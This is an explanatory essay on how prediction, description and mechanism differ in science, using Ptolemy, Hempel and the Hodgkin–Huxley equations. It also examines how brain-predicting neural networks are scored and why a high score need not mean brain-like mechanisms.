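# Prediction, Description and Mechanism in Neuroscience and Machine Learning

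## What separates prediction, description and mechanism?

A scientific model can offer a prediction, a description or a mechanism, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A prediction is a claim about how an observation will turn out. A description covers what a system does, or what its activity correlates with, and leaves open what produces it. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. Philosophers and astronomers have long argued over these distinctions, which now also matter in neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability. Neuroscientists rank models of the brain by how well they predict recordings, on platforms such as Brain-Score. Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, and report finding "circuits" inside it.

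Planetary motion is the classic example. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy modelled each planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth near the middle. These circles don't exist, but with suitable sizes and speeds they gave the planets' positions in the night sky well enough that astronomers relied on the model for more than a thousand years. Newton's theory of 1687 also gave positions, but it derived them from a force that depends on the masses of bodies and the distance between them. Astronomers could therefore apply it to situations nobody had yet observed, such as the path of a newly sighted comet or the Earth's orbit if the Sun were half as heavy. Epicycles fitted to the past positions of Mars cannot be used to calculate either. However, Newton's laws are inaccurate at speeds near that of light, and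 Newton admitted that he did not know what produces gravity.

A description can be precise without identifying causes. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen fall at wavelengths of 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4) ångströms, where n is a whole number from 3 upwards. For n = 3 the formula gives 6562, the red line, and for n = 4 it gives 4861, the blue-green one. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), groups Balmer's formula with Ptolemy's circles. The formula gives the right wavelengths but does not explain why hydrogen emits light at those wavelengths and no others.

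Statistical vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. When a regression "explains" 60 per cent of the variance in a brain recording, this means only that the fitted values account for that share of the variation. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), finds researchers confusing this statistical sense with the scientific one. Thompson's example is the Algonauts project, a challenge to model the visual brain. The project scored models on prediction, but its organisers attributed the "unexplained" part of the brain signal to the models capturing neural mechanisms too poorly.

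In an intervention, an experimenter changes one part of a system to see what else changes. This can distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but has side effects such as involuntary movements and headaches. An algorithm might use these side effects to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve. But curing the headache with a painkiller that doesn't affect dopamine should leave the Parkinson's symptoms unchanged. A relation that holds under such interventions may be causal, but finding the mechanism also requires measuring and manipulating the component processes.

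### Hempel's thesis and its counterexamples

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation barely distinguished it from prediction. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and a statement of the particular conditions. A prediction has the same logical form, and on this view the two differ only in what the reasoner already knows. The same derivation explains an eclipse if the reasoner has already seen it and predicts the eclipse if it is made beforehand. The idea is appealing because the calculation that forecasts an eclipse does seem to show why it happens.

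Many sound predictions explain nothing. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, so one can derive from that regularity and today's reading that a storm is coming. But the barometer does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and is part of the weather system that brings the rain, so forcing the needle down by hand would not change the weather. Craver gives a similar example, in which a model of a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise.

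A defender of Hempel can dismiss the barometer rule as too flimsy to count as a law, but cannot say the same of the rule in the flagpole case, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length h/tan θ. A ten-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a ten-metre shadow, and this derivation does explain the shadow. One can derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle just as rigorously, but nobody supposes that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Craver makes the same point with a pendulum. A physicist can use one equation to compute its period from its length or its length from its period, although only the length is a cause. The equations do not show the direction of causation, but interventions do. Making the pole taller lengthens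 its shadow, whereas waiting until evening lengthens the shadow without changing the pole.

By 1965 Hempel still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer and flagpole examples are counterexamples only to the second claim.

### What counts as a mechanism, and when a model captures one

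Many philosophers of biology concluded that explaining a phenomenon usually means describing what produces it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its examples come from molecular biology and neurobiology. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, one cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the voltage of the next cell. Position and timing matter as much as the parts, since transmitter released too far away would have no effect. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the activities that the arrows represent. If nobody can name the activity for an arrow, the explanation has a gap, which a word such as "encode" or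 "process" can easily hide.

*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) adopts a minimal definition of mechanism from the philosopher Stuart Glennan. It requires organised parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon, but it does not require regularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally declined to set strict necessary and sufficient conditions for what counts as a mechanism.

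Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the idea into a test for equations and computer models. On their view, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Ptolemy's deferents fail this test because they correspond to nothing in the sky.

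Cases from neuroscience are less clear-cut. One model that Kaplan and Craver examine, the difference of Gaussians, captures how strongly a cell early in the visual pathway responds to light at each point by subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrow one. The model can also pick out edges in an image. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a paper on deep neural networks, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out that it is a further claim that the cells themselves find edges by computing this difference. That claim needs its own evidence, because very different devices can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Craver notes that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply correctly, though hardly anyone multiplies that way in their head. Craver calls an account of parts that could produce a phenomenon a "how-possibly" model, and an account of the parts that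 do produce it a "how-actually" model.

### The nerve impulse

Philosophers often return to the equations for the nerve impulse developed by the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. The equations predicted a great deal, though some of their variables corresponded to no known structure. The impulse, or action potential, is a rapid swing in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. In the summer of 1949, Hodgkin and Huxley recorded from the squid's giant nerve fibre with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to do so. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how Hodgkin and Huxley separated the currents. They replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and the early inward current disappeared. This left the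 potassium current, which they subtracted from the total to get the sodium current.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, combined the results in one equation for the total current I:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

The terms on the right are, in order, the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. V is the membrane voltage, measured from its resting value. Each ionic current is a conductance (how easily the ion crosses the membrane) multiplied by a driving voltage. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and determine how much of the maximum conductance (gK or gNa) is available at any moment. Each follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where the rates α and β depend on V.

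Hodgkin and Huxley chose the rates and powers in their equations to fit the voltage-clamp recordings. They used the fourth power because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but starts to fall at once. An exponential rise starts flat when raised to the fourth power, while an exponential fall raised to the fourth power is still an exponential. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

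Hodgkin and Huxley then let the voltage vary freely in the equations and calculated what the fibre should do. With no further adjustment, the equations gave an impulse of roughly the right height, shape and duration. For one fibre they gave a conduction speed of 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts and the observed one about 8. The equations also reproduced the period after an impulse in which the fibre will not fire again, and the odd fact that a fibre may fire when an inward current stops. But the calculated peaks were too sharp. The calculated exchange of potassium ions during each impulse was also too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this. Still, the constants came from one kind of experiment and the equations were tested against others, which is far more demanding than fitting the original recordings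 well.

None of it settled how ions cross the membrane, whose thickness and composition were then unknown. Hodgkin and Huxley did offer a physical interpretation of n⁴, in which potassium crosses only when four charged particles are all in the right place, and each is there with probability n. But experience had made them cautious, and they added that this interpretation was unlikely to be correct. In an earlier model of theirs, a charged molecule carried sodium across the membrane. The predicted relation between current and voltage agreed reasonably well with the one observed 0.2 milliseconds after a change of voltage, but the model also required a large outward current before the inward one, and the experiments showed no sign of it. In *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, Huxley (2002) recalled that a paper they published in 1945 had offered four possible explanations, all of them wrong.

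The missing parts turned out to be ion channels, protein pores that open and close. Hodgkin and Huxley never used the term in their papers. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille's recollection that, as late as the early 1970s, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" at a meeting to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. Much of the evidence that changed their minds came from interventions. Catacuzzeno and colleagues recount that tetrodotoxin, a fish toxin, blocked the sodium current but not the potassium current, while tetraethylammonium did the reverse, which suggested that the two ions took separate routes. Clay Armstrong then attached a longer tail to the tetraethylammonium molecule and applied it from inside the fibre. The potassium current started and then died away, as if the molecule were plugging a pore that had just opened. A carrier could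 not explain this. Recordings from single channels followed, then cloning in the 1980s and X-ray structures around the turn of the century.

Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 discussion supports both sides of the debate over whether their equations explained the nerve impulse. They wrote that the agreement with experiment did not show that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of the changes in permeability, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted equally well. In the next paragraph, they called permeability changes of the kind they had measured "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena.

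Craver builds on the first remark, arguing that the variables n, m and h fit the data without describing what produces them, much as epicycles do, and that a lookup table of conductances could have taken their place. Craver grants that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about membranes and ions, amounted to a sketch of an explanation. Craver's later paper, *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, uses the case to argue against Hempel. Hodgkin and Huxley derived the impulse from laws of physics and chemistry plus background conditions, as Hempel required of an explanation, yet they denied that they had explained it.

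Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, starts from the second remark and argues that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecules deliberately. This abstraction let them show how the behaviour of the whole cell arises from many small molecular events, an explanation that does not need the structure of each gate. Later discoveries barely affect this argument. The potassium channel does have four subunits, which fits n⁴, but they twist open a water-filled pore instead of travelling across the membrane as the imagined particles did. Craver attributes the partial match to luck.

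Kaplan and Craver's own requirement suggests that the equations had a good claim to explain why the voltage rises and falls, given how the conductances change, but only described how the conductances change. Already in 1952, the sodium and potassium currents in the equation corresponded to movements of ions that an experimenter could abolish and restore, whereas nobody could identify parts corresponding to the variables n, m and h. A fair amount of the disagreement is therefore about which phenomenon the model was supposed to explain, which Colaço and colleagues advise researchers to settle before they ask whether any model explains it. There is still disagreement over whether an account at one level can explain anything before somebody has worked out the level below. If it cannot, then Newton did not explain the orbits of the planets either, and few mechanists would want to say that.

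### Explanations without mechanisms

Machamer and colleagues did not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. When we want to explain why many different systems behave alike, the details of any one system are a distraction. For example, neurons with very different molecular make-up can show the same relation between input current and firing rate. Ross opposes Kaplan and Craver on this ground in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*. As Thompson summarises the case, mathematicians can reduce all the neurons in a class that shares this relation to a single simple model, and the reduction shows why their molecular differences do not matter to the behaviour they share.

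Khalifa and colleagues also list explanations based on the layout of a network. In a "small-world" network, most connections are local but a few long ones link distant neighbourhoods, so signals spread faster than in a regular lattice. Researchers have used this to explain how the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* passes information efficiently, without specifying what any particular neuron does. Mechanists reply either that such accounts are not real explanations or that they are abbreviated descriptions of mechanisms. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins also appeal to a suitable level of abstraction when they defend deep networks as explanations of vision.

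Even the small-world explanation goes beyond a correlation between layout and speed. It implies that rewiring the same neurons into a lattice, with the same number of connections, would slow the signals down. Changing a barometer's reading, by contrast, would have no effect on the storm.

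## How are models of the brain scored?

Neuroscientists score a model of the brain by comparing its predictions with recordings that were not used to fit it. These models are called encoding models, and they predict the brain's response to a stimulus, such as a picture or a sentence. Most consist of an artificial neural network, often built for another purpose, and a regression that predicts brain activity from the network's internal activity. The score is called neural predictivity, or "brain score".

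### From recordings to a score

An experimenter first shows a set of stimuli to an animal or a person, ideally several times each, and averages the responses at each recording site. A site may be a single neuron, an electrode or a voxel, which is a small block of tissue in a brain scan. The researcher then feeds the same stimuli to the network and notes the activity of every unit in one of its layers. This gives a table X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and a list y of the site's responses. The regression looks for weights w that turn one into the other:

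y = Xw + ε

Here ε is whatever the weighted sum fails to match. A layer may have thousands of units, often more than there are stimuli, and with that much freedom ordinary regression can match the training responses perfectly, noise included. Researchers therefore regularise it, which means restricting the weights. Ridge regression, a common method, chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

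The first term is the squared error and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Some groups instead use partial least squares, which reduces the layer to a few combinations of units that vary along with the responses.

The researcher fits the weights on some of the stimuli, commonly 80 per cent, and uses them to predict the responses to the rest. The score for the site is the correlation between the predictions p and the measured responses y:

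r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A bar marks an average over the held-out stimuli. The score for a brain area is usually the median across sites, and researchers usually report the result for the network's best-scoring layer.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and fitting to the training images gave them weights of 4 and −2 on top of a baseline of 10 spikes per second. Four new images produce activities of (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 1) in the two units, so the predicted rates are 14, 16, 6 and 20 spikes per second. The neuron fires at 12, 20, 9 and 15. Both lists average 14, and the formula gives r = 58/√(104 × 66), or 0.70.

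### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. To find it, a researcher can split the repeated presentations into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages.

Suppose this correlation is 0.68 for the neuron in the example. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for each half having only half the data and gives a reliability of 0.81 for the full average. The square root of the reliability, 0.90, is the expected correlation between the neuron's true response and its noisy average. Dividing 0.70 by 0.90 gives a normalised score of 0.78.

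Squaring a correlation gives a share of variance, so a paper could report the same fit as 0.70, 0.78, 49 per cent of the variance or 60 per cent of the "explainable" variance. Ceilings also differ in what a model must predict to reach them. A model must capture a single neuron's peculiarities to reach a ceiling based on repeated recordings from that neuron, but if the ceiling is based on other people's brains, it only has to predict a person's brain responses as well as other people's recordings do.

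### Object recognition in monkeys

Before 2014, researchers had good models of the early stages of the visual cortex but not of the later ones. Monkeys and humans recognise objects using a chain of areas, the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at thousands of pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They also generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. For each network, they measured how well a classifier could sort the pictures into eight categories from the network's output, and how well that output predicted the responses in IT.

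Networks that were better at categorising were also better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those the researchers optimised for categorising. They then built a larger network, tuned on pictures of entirely different objects, which categorised as well as a classifier applied to the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. Only the final regression weights depended on neural recordings.

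Because many IT neurons prefer certain categories, Yamins and colleagues tested whether knowing an object's category was enough to predict IT as well as the network did. Their hypothetical observer, which knew the correct category of every picture, predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network, and it predicted practically nothing in V4. They concluded that the need to recognise objects and a layered architecture had together shaped the visual cortex, or in their words that "biological performance optimization directly shaped neural mechanisms". This is a claim about why the cortex has the responses it has, and it does not identify the neurons and connections that produce them.

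*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a public ranking. Its composite score was the mean of three results: the correlation for V4, the correlation for IT, and a measure of whether the images that are difficult for people are also difficult for the network. The top network, DenseNet-169, scored 0.663 for V4, 0.606 for IT and 0.378 for the comparison with people, for an average of 0.549. The respective ceilings were 0.892, 0.817 and 0.497. The V4 and IT ceilings are the reliabilities themselves. Taking the square root, as in the worked example, would raise the IT ceiling to about 0.90 and widen the gap between it and the networks' scores.

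Accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92 among networks that scored below 70 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, but no significant correlation among networks that scored above 70 per cent. The most accurate network, at 82.9 per cent, ranked only thirteenth on Brain-Score. A small network with an accuracy of 48 per cent scored 0.592 on IT, almost as high as the winner.

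Later results further weakened the link between recognition accuracy and predicting the brain. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, plotted networks from the Brain-Score platform and found that recognition accuracy was unrelated, or slightly negatively related, to how well the networks predicted V1 and V2. They also noted that among the most accurate networks, predictions of IT had worsened as recognition improved. Training networks to recognise objects helped to predict IT in 2014, but further gains in recognition have not continued to improve predictions of the brain.

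Schrimpf and colleagues started from the premise that the networks most functionally similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". They therefore described their top three networks as the best current models of the mechanisms of object recognition, and they took the gap between the scores and the ceilings as a sign that no network had yet captured all of those mechanisms. However, they cautioned that the score shows that one model is better than another but not why.

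### Language models and human readers

The same steps work for sentences. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In the second, people with electrodes on the brain's surface read single sentences word by word. In the third, people listened to five-minute stories in an fMRI scanner. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained to predict the next word of a text. It scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the first two sets and 32 per cent on the third.

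The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the electrodes and 0.20 for the stories. A score of 100 per cent on the passages therefore means a correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings, which explains roughly a tenth of their variance. Participants had read each sentence in the passages only three times, whereas the monkeys in the Brain-Score data had seen each picture about 50 times. The ceiling came from predicting one participant's responses from those of the others, so it left out anything reliable but peculiar to one reader.

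Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain", based mostly on a pattern across models. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relation.

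They also scored randomised networks, which have the same design as the trained models but random weights, so that only the regression learns anything. The randomised GPT2-xl still averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling across the three sets. The number of units alone did not explain this, because random codes for individual words, with as many dimensions but none of the network's architecture, averaged below 15 per cent. The researchers took the result as evidence that architecture matters, and speculated that evolution might likewise equip the cortex with a structure that makes language easy to learn. The result also means that a network can reach about half of the possible score without learning to predict words.

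### Foundation models and "digital twins"

More recent models learn directly from brain recordings, on a much larger scale. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The animals watched natural videos while a microscope picked up the calcium signals that accompany firing. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The researchers trained a shared "core" on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. To model a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, its running and pupil size, and the link from the core to each neuron.

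They divided each correlation by a ceiling calculated from N repeats of the same stimulus:

CCmax = √[(N × Var(ȳ) − V) / ((N − 1) × Var(ȳ))]

Var(ȳ) is the variance over time of the response averaged across repeats, and V is the average variance of the individual repeats. The fraction estimates how much of the averaged response is signal, so this is the same kind of ceiling as the 0.90 in the worked example.

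With less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, the foundation model's median normalised correlation passed 0.65, or about 42 per cent of the explainable variance. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to reach that score. The foundation model also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training, including moving dots, noise patterns and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the correlation passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video. When the researchers used the model to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation, the median error was 4 degrees among roughly the most sharply tuned tenth of neurons.

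Wang and colleagues went further than most scoring studies by relating their model to anatomy. In the model, each neuron has its own set of 512 weights linking it to the core. From these weights, a classifier correctly identified which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance, although the model's training had included no anatomical data. They described the work as progress towards "an accurate functional digital twin of the mouse visual system", on which researchers could run as many simulated experiments as they liked, even after the animal's death.

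In March 2026 Meta applied the term to people, calling its model of fMRI responses to images, video, sound and text a "digital twin of human neural activity" in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026). The previous version learned from scans of four people, and the new one draws on more than 700. Meta says the model predicts responses for new people, languages and tasks without further training, has 70 times the resolution of similar models, and will let researchers test theories without needing human subjects for every experiment. The announcement gives no correlations or noise ceilings, so it isn't enough to compare the model with the earlier scores.

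Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that a simulator could one day produce activity that no test can tell apart from a particular brain's, but they point out that this predictive success would not by itself supply a mechanism. They discuss the mouse model along with Centaur, a model of human choices, and judge that the mouse model's links to anatomy do not reveal how the cortex computes. The neuron's 512 weights summarise what it responds to, and cells of different types respond differently. That is a real finding about mice, but the model's core need not be wired like a mouse's cortex to produce it.

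How a digital twin works can itself be unclear. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a leading digital twin as a physiologist would study an animal, presenting stimuli and characterising each artificial neuron by its responses. The Transmitter's essay *Why neural foundation models work* is optimistic that such models can expose regularities common to many brains, but leaves open whether anyone will be able to compress them into something as easy to think with as Newton's laws.

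### From "predicts the brain" to "works like the brain"

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin object to inferring a shared mechanism from a good score. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), they translate published claims about models into formal logic and argue that the reasoning often affirms the consequent. The reasoning is that if a model works as the brain does, it will predict the brain's activity; this model predicts the brain's activity; therefore it works as the brain does. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a model that works differently could also predict the brain's activity.

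The 2018 Brain-Score paper avoids the formal error by using the reverse premise, which goes from functional similarity to similar mechanisms. This makes the argument valid, but the premise is itself in dispute, and no score can establish it. The argument from a poor score to a missing mechanism is stronger. If a model that works like the brain will predict well, it validly follows that a model that predicts badly does not work like the brain. But the premise here may not always hold. Schrimpf and Kubilius's team remarked that a single model may be unable to match the quirks of every individual monkey's neurons, so a faithful model of the species could still fall short of the ceiling.

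In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Marco Del Giudice defines the fallacy as using a model optimised for prediction to explain something, without considering what was lost in optimising it. Such models are often deliberately biased to stop them fitting noise, or are too complex to interpret. Different models trained on the same data can also be biased in different ways, and so predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations.

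Suppose, for example, that two units in a layer respond identically to every image, and their activity matches a neuron's. Ridge regression gives the two units equal weights, because weights of 0.5 and 0.5 incur a smaller penalty than weights of 1 and 0 (0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, whereas 1² is 1). A method that favours using few units could put all the weight on one of them. Both sets of weights give the same predictions, but a researcher who read them as a wiring diagram would infer that the neuron has two inputs in the first case and one in the second.

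Defenders of scoring can reply that science rarely offers deductive proof. Evidence that does not prove a hypothesis can still make it more probable, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a network shares the brain's mechanism, and that a network sharing it would have a 90 per cent chance of getting a high score. If networks with other mechanisms reached that score only 30 per cent of the time, a high score would triple the odds and raise the probability to 43 per cent. If they reached it 80 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to 22 per cent.

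So how strongly a good score supports a model depends mainly on how often a wrong model would score as well, which the score alone doesn't show. Control models help estimate this. The category observer of 2014 made it less plausible that any good categoriser would predict IT equally well, which strengthened the case for a layered network. The 51 per cent from a randomised GPT2-xl weakens the claim that training on prediction makes a model resemble the brain, at least for that part of the score. The correlation with next-word accuracy is better evidence for the claim, but it also has a rival explanation. The 2021 paper notes that learning to predict words seems to produce the most generally useful representations of language, and a brain that had acquired useful representations in some other way might match them as well.

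How much a good score supports a hypothesis also depends on what the hypothesis says. "The visual cortex builds up its responses in stages" is a modest claim, and the 2014 results support it fairly well. The claim that the cortex carries out the same operations as a particular network has many more rivals that would produce the same score. The mouse model's success with moving dots and noise patterns is strong evidence against the idea that it merely learned the statistics of responses to natural videos. But if two mechanisms respond identically to every image, they would pass that test equally well, and the ratio comparing them in Bayes' theorem is exactly one.

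## Why can a model score well without working like the brain?

A network that works nothing like the brain can still predict brain activity, for two main reasons. First, the regression that links the network to the recordings can make up for many differences between the two and hardly penalises certain errors. Second, the recordings often contain patterns, such as a slow drift in the signal, that a model can predict without processing what the person sees or reads.

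### Errors that cost almost nothing

Suppose a neuron's response really is a weighted sum of a network's features, with true weights w*, and the regression arrives at weights w. For a stimulus with features x, the prediction is off by (w − w*)ᵀx. If each feature averages zero across the stimuli, the mean squared error is

(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the stimuli and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula becomes a sum of the squared error in each weight times the variance of its feature. A weight can therefore be badly wrong and add almost nothing to the prediction error if its feature varies little.

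Suppose a network has two features, with variances of 1 and 0.001. The neuron has no noise and responds only to the first feature, so its true weights are w* = (1, 0), but the fitted weights are (1, 5). The squared error is 5² × 0.001, or 0.025. The neuron's own variance is 1, so the model has an R² of 0.975, which most neuroscientists would consider very good. Suppose someone then uses the model to drive the neuron, by changing the image so that the features move in the direction of the fitted weights. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the features by (0.196, 0.981). The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 5.1, but the response rises by only 0.196. A step of the same length along the true weights would raise it by 1.

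Noise in real recordings makes such a mistake easy. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a weight is roughly σ/√(nv), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of images and v is the variance of the feature. With 100 images and a σ of 1, the standard error is 0.1 for the first weight and 3.2 for the second, so noise alone could plausibly produce an estimate of 5 for the second weight if its true value were zero. Ridge regression would shrink the second weight whether or not the neuron responded to the second feature. If the true weights were (1, 5) and the fitted ones (1, 0), the R² would be 0.976, practically the same as before.

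Testing on held-out images from the same collection does not help, because they have the same Σ. The test needs images in which the second feature varies a lot. If its variance rose to 1, the model with weights (1, 5) would have a squared error of 25 and do far worse than guessing the neuron's average response.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) make this argument about models of the visual cortex in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Fine detail contributes little variance in natural images, so it corresponds to the second feature. They offer the theory to explain why some networks that predict neurons well fail when researchers use them to synthesise images that drive those neurons. The theory also accounts for the odd finding that some of these networks can still predict which images made with other networks will drive the neurons. Similarly, the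 faulty weights in the example correctly predict that a unit step along the first feature raises the response by 1, and are wrong only when the second feature changes. The theory rests on a simplified linear model and assumes that real neurons respond mainly to variation that natural images contain.

### Many networks with similar scores

If the score is this tolerant, very different networks should get similar scores. Colin Conwell, Jacob Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, compared 224 vision networks with human brain scans. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and so did networks trained for quite different purposes. The choice of training images mattered more. Conwell's team noted that many networks had similarly high scores although their internal representations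 clearly differed, and suggested that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out what a good score can consist of. They split a layer's activity into independent patterns across the stimuli, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix XXᵀ. Each pattern i has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how strongly the layer varies along it, and an alignment Wᵢ, which is the share of the brain responses' variance that lies along it. After training on p stimuli, the expected prediction error, as a fraction of the total, is

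E = Σᵢ WᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

The numbers κ and γ are the same for every pattern and depend on the eigenvalues, the number of stimuli and the ridge penalty. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, the error along a pattern falls to a quarter when pλᵢ equals κ, and to a hundredth when pλᵢ is nine times κ. Regression therefore needs fewer examples to learn a layer's strong patterns than its weak ones. A layer predicts the brain well if the brain's variance lies mostly along patterns that the regression can learn from the available data.

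The same total error can arise in different ways. An error of 0.3 might come entirely from one pattern that the regression fails to learn, or from nine patterns that each contribute about 0.033. Canatar and colleagues distinguish these cases by a radius R, the square root of the summed squares of these contributions, and a dimension D, which measures how widely the error is spread across patterns. The total error is R√D. In the first case R is 0.3 and D is 1, and in the second R is 0.1 and D is 9.

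They tested the theory on 516 stages of 32 networks, using recordings from four areas of the macaque visual cortex. The errors it predicted closely matched the measured ones, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Stages with similar total errors often had quite different values of R and D, which a ranking by score would hide.

The theory can also show why one stage predicts better than another, because the eigenvalues and alignments can be swapped separately. Canatar and colleagues combined the eigenvalues from a network's first stage with the alignments from its last, and vice versa. For IT, using the late alignments reduced the error, so later stages share more of IT's patterns. For V1, using the early eigenvalues reduced the error, but it hardly mattered which stage the alignments came from. An early layer can thus predict V1 better than a late layer because of how its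 variance is distributed, without matching V1's patterns any better.

### The dispute over dimensionality

If the distribution of variance affects the score, a network might do well simply by offering the regression a greater variety of features. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this variety with the effective dimensionality of a layer:

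ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Three units that always rise and fall together have an effective dimensionality (ED) of 1, and three that vary independently by equal amounts have an ED of 3. Elmoznino and Bonner compared 568 layers, mostly from one family of convolutional networks, and found that layers with a higher ED tended to better predict both activity in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex and human brain scans. This held even after allowing for depth and the number of parameters, and overfitting could not explain it because they scored every layer on new images. Many researchers had expected the best models of the visual cortex to have a low ED, on the theory that the brain compresses images by discarding irrelevant detail.

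Elmoznino and Bonner regard high dimensionality as a real strength of these models, partly because it also helped networks learn new categories of object. But their simulations suggest a less favourable interpretation. A model with a single dimension can predict the brain only if that dimension is exactly the right one, whereas a model with very many dimensions needs only a partial match, since the regression can pick out the useful ones and ignore the rest. On this interpretation, a high-dimensional network is likely to contain the dimensions the regression needs, but this is weak evidence that the brain uses the same dimensions in the same way.

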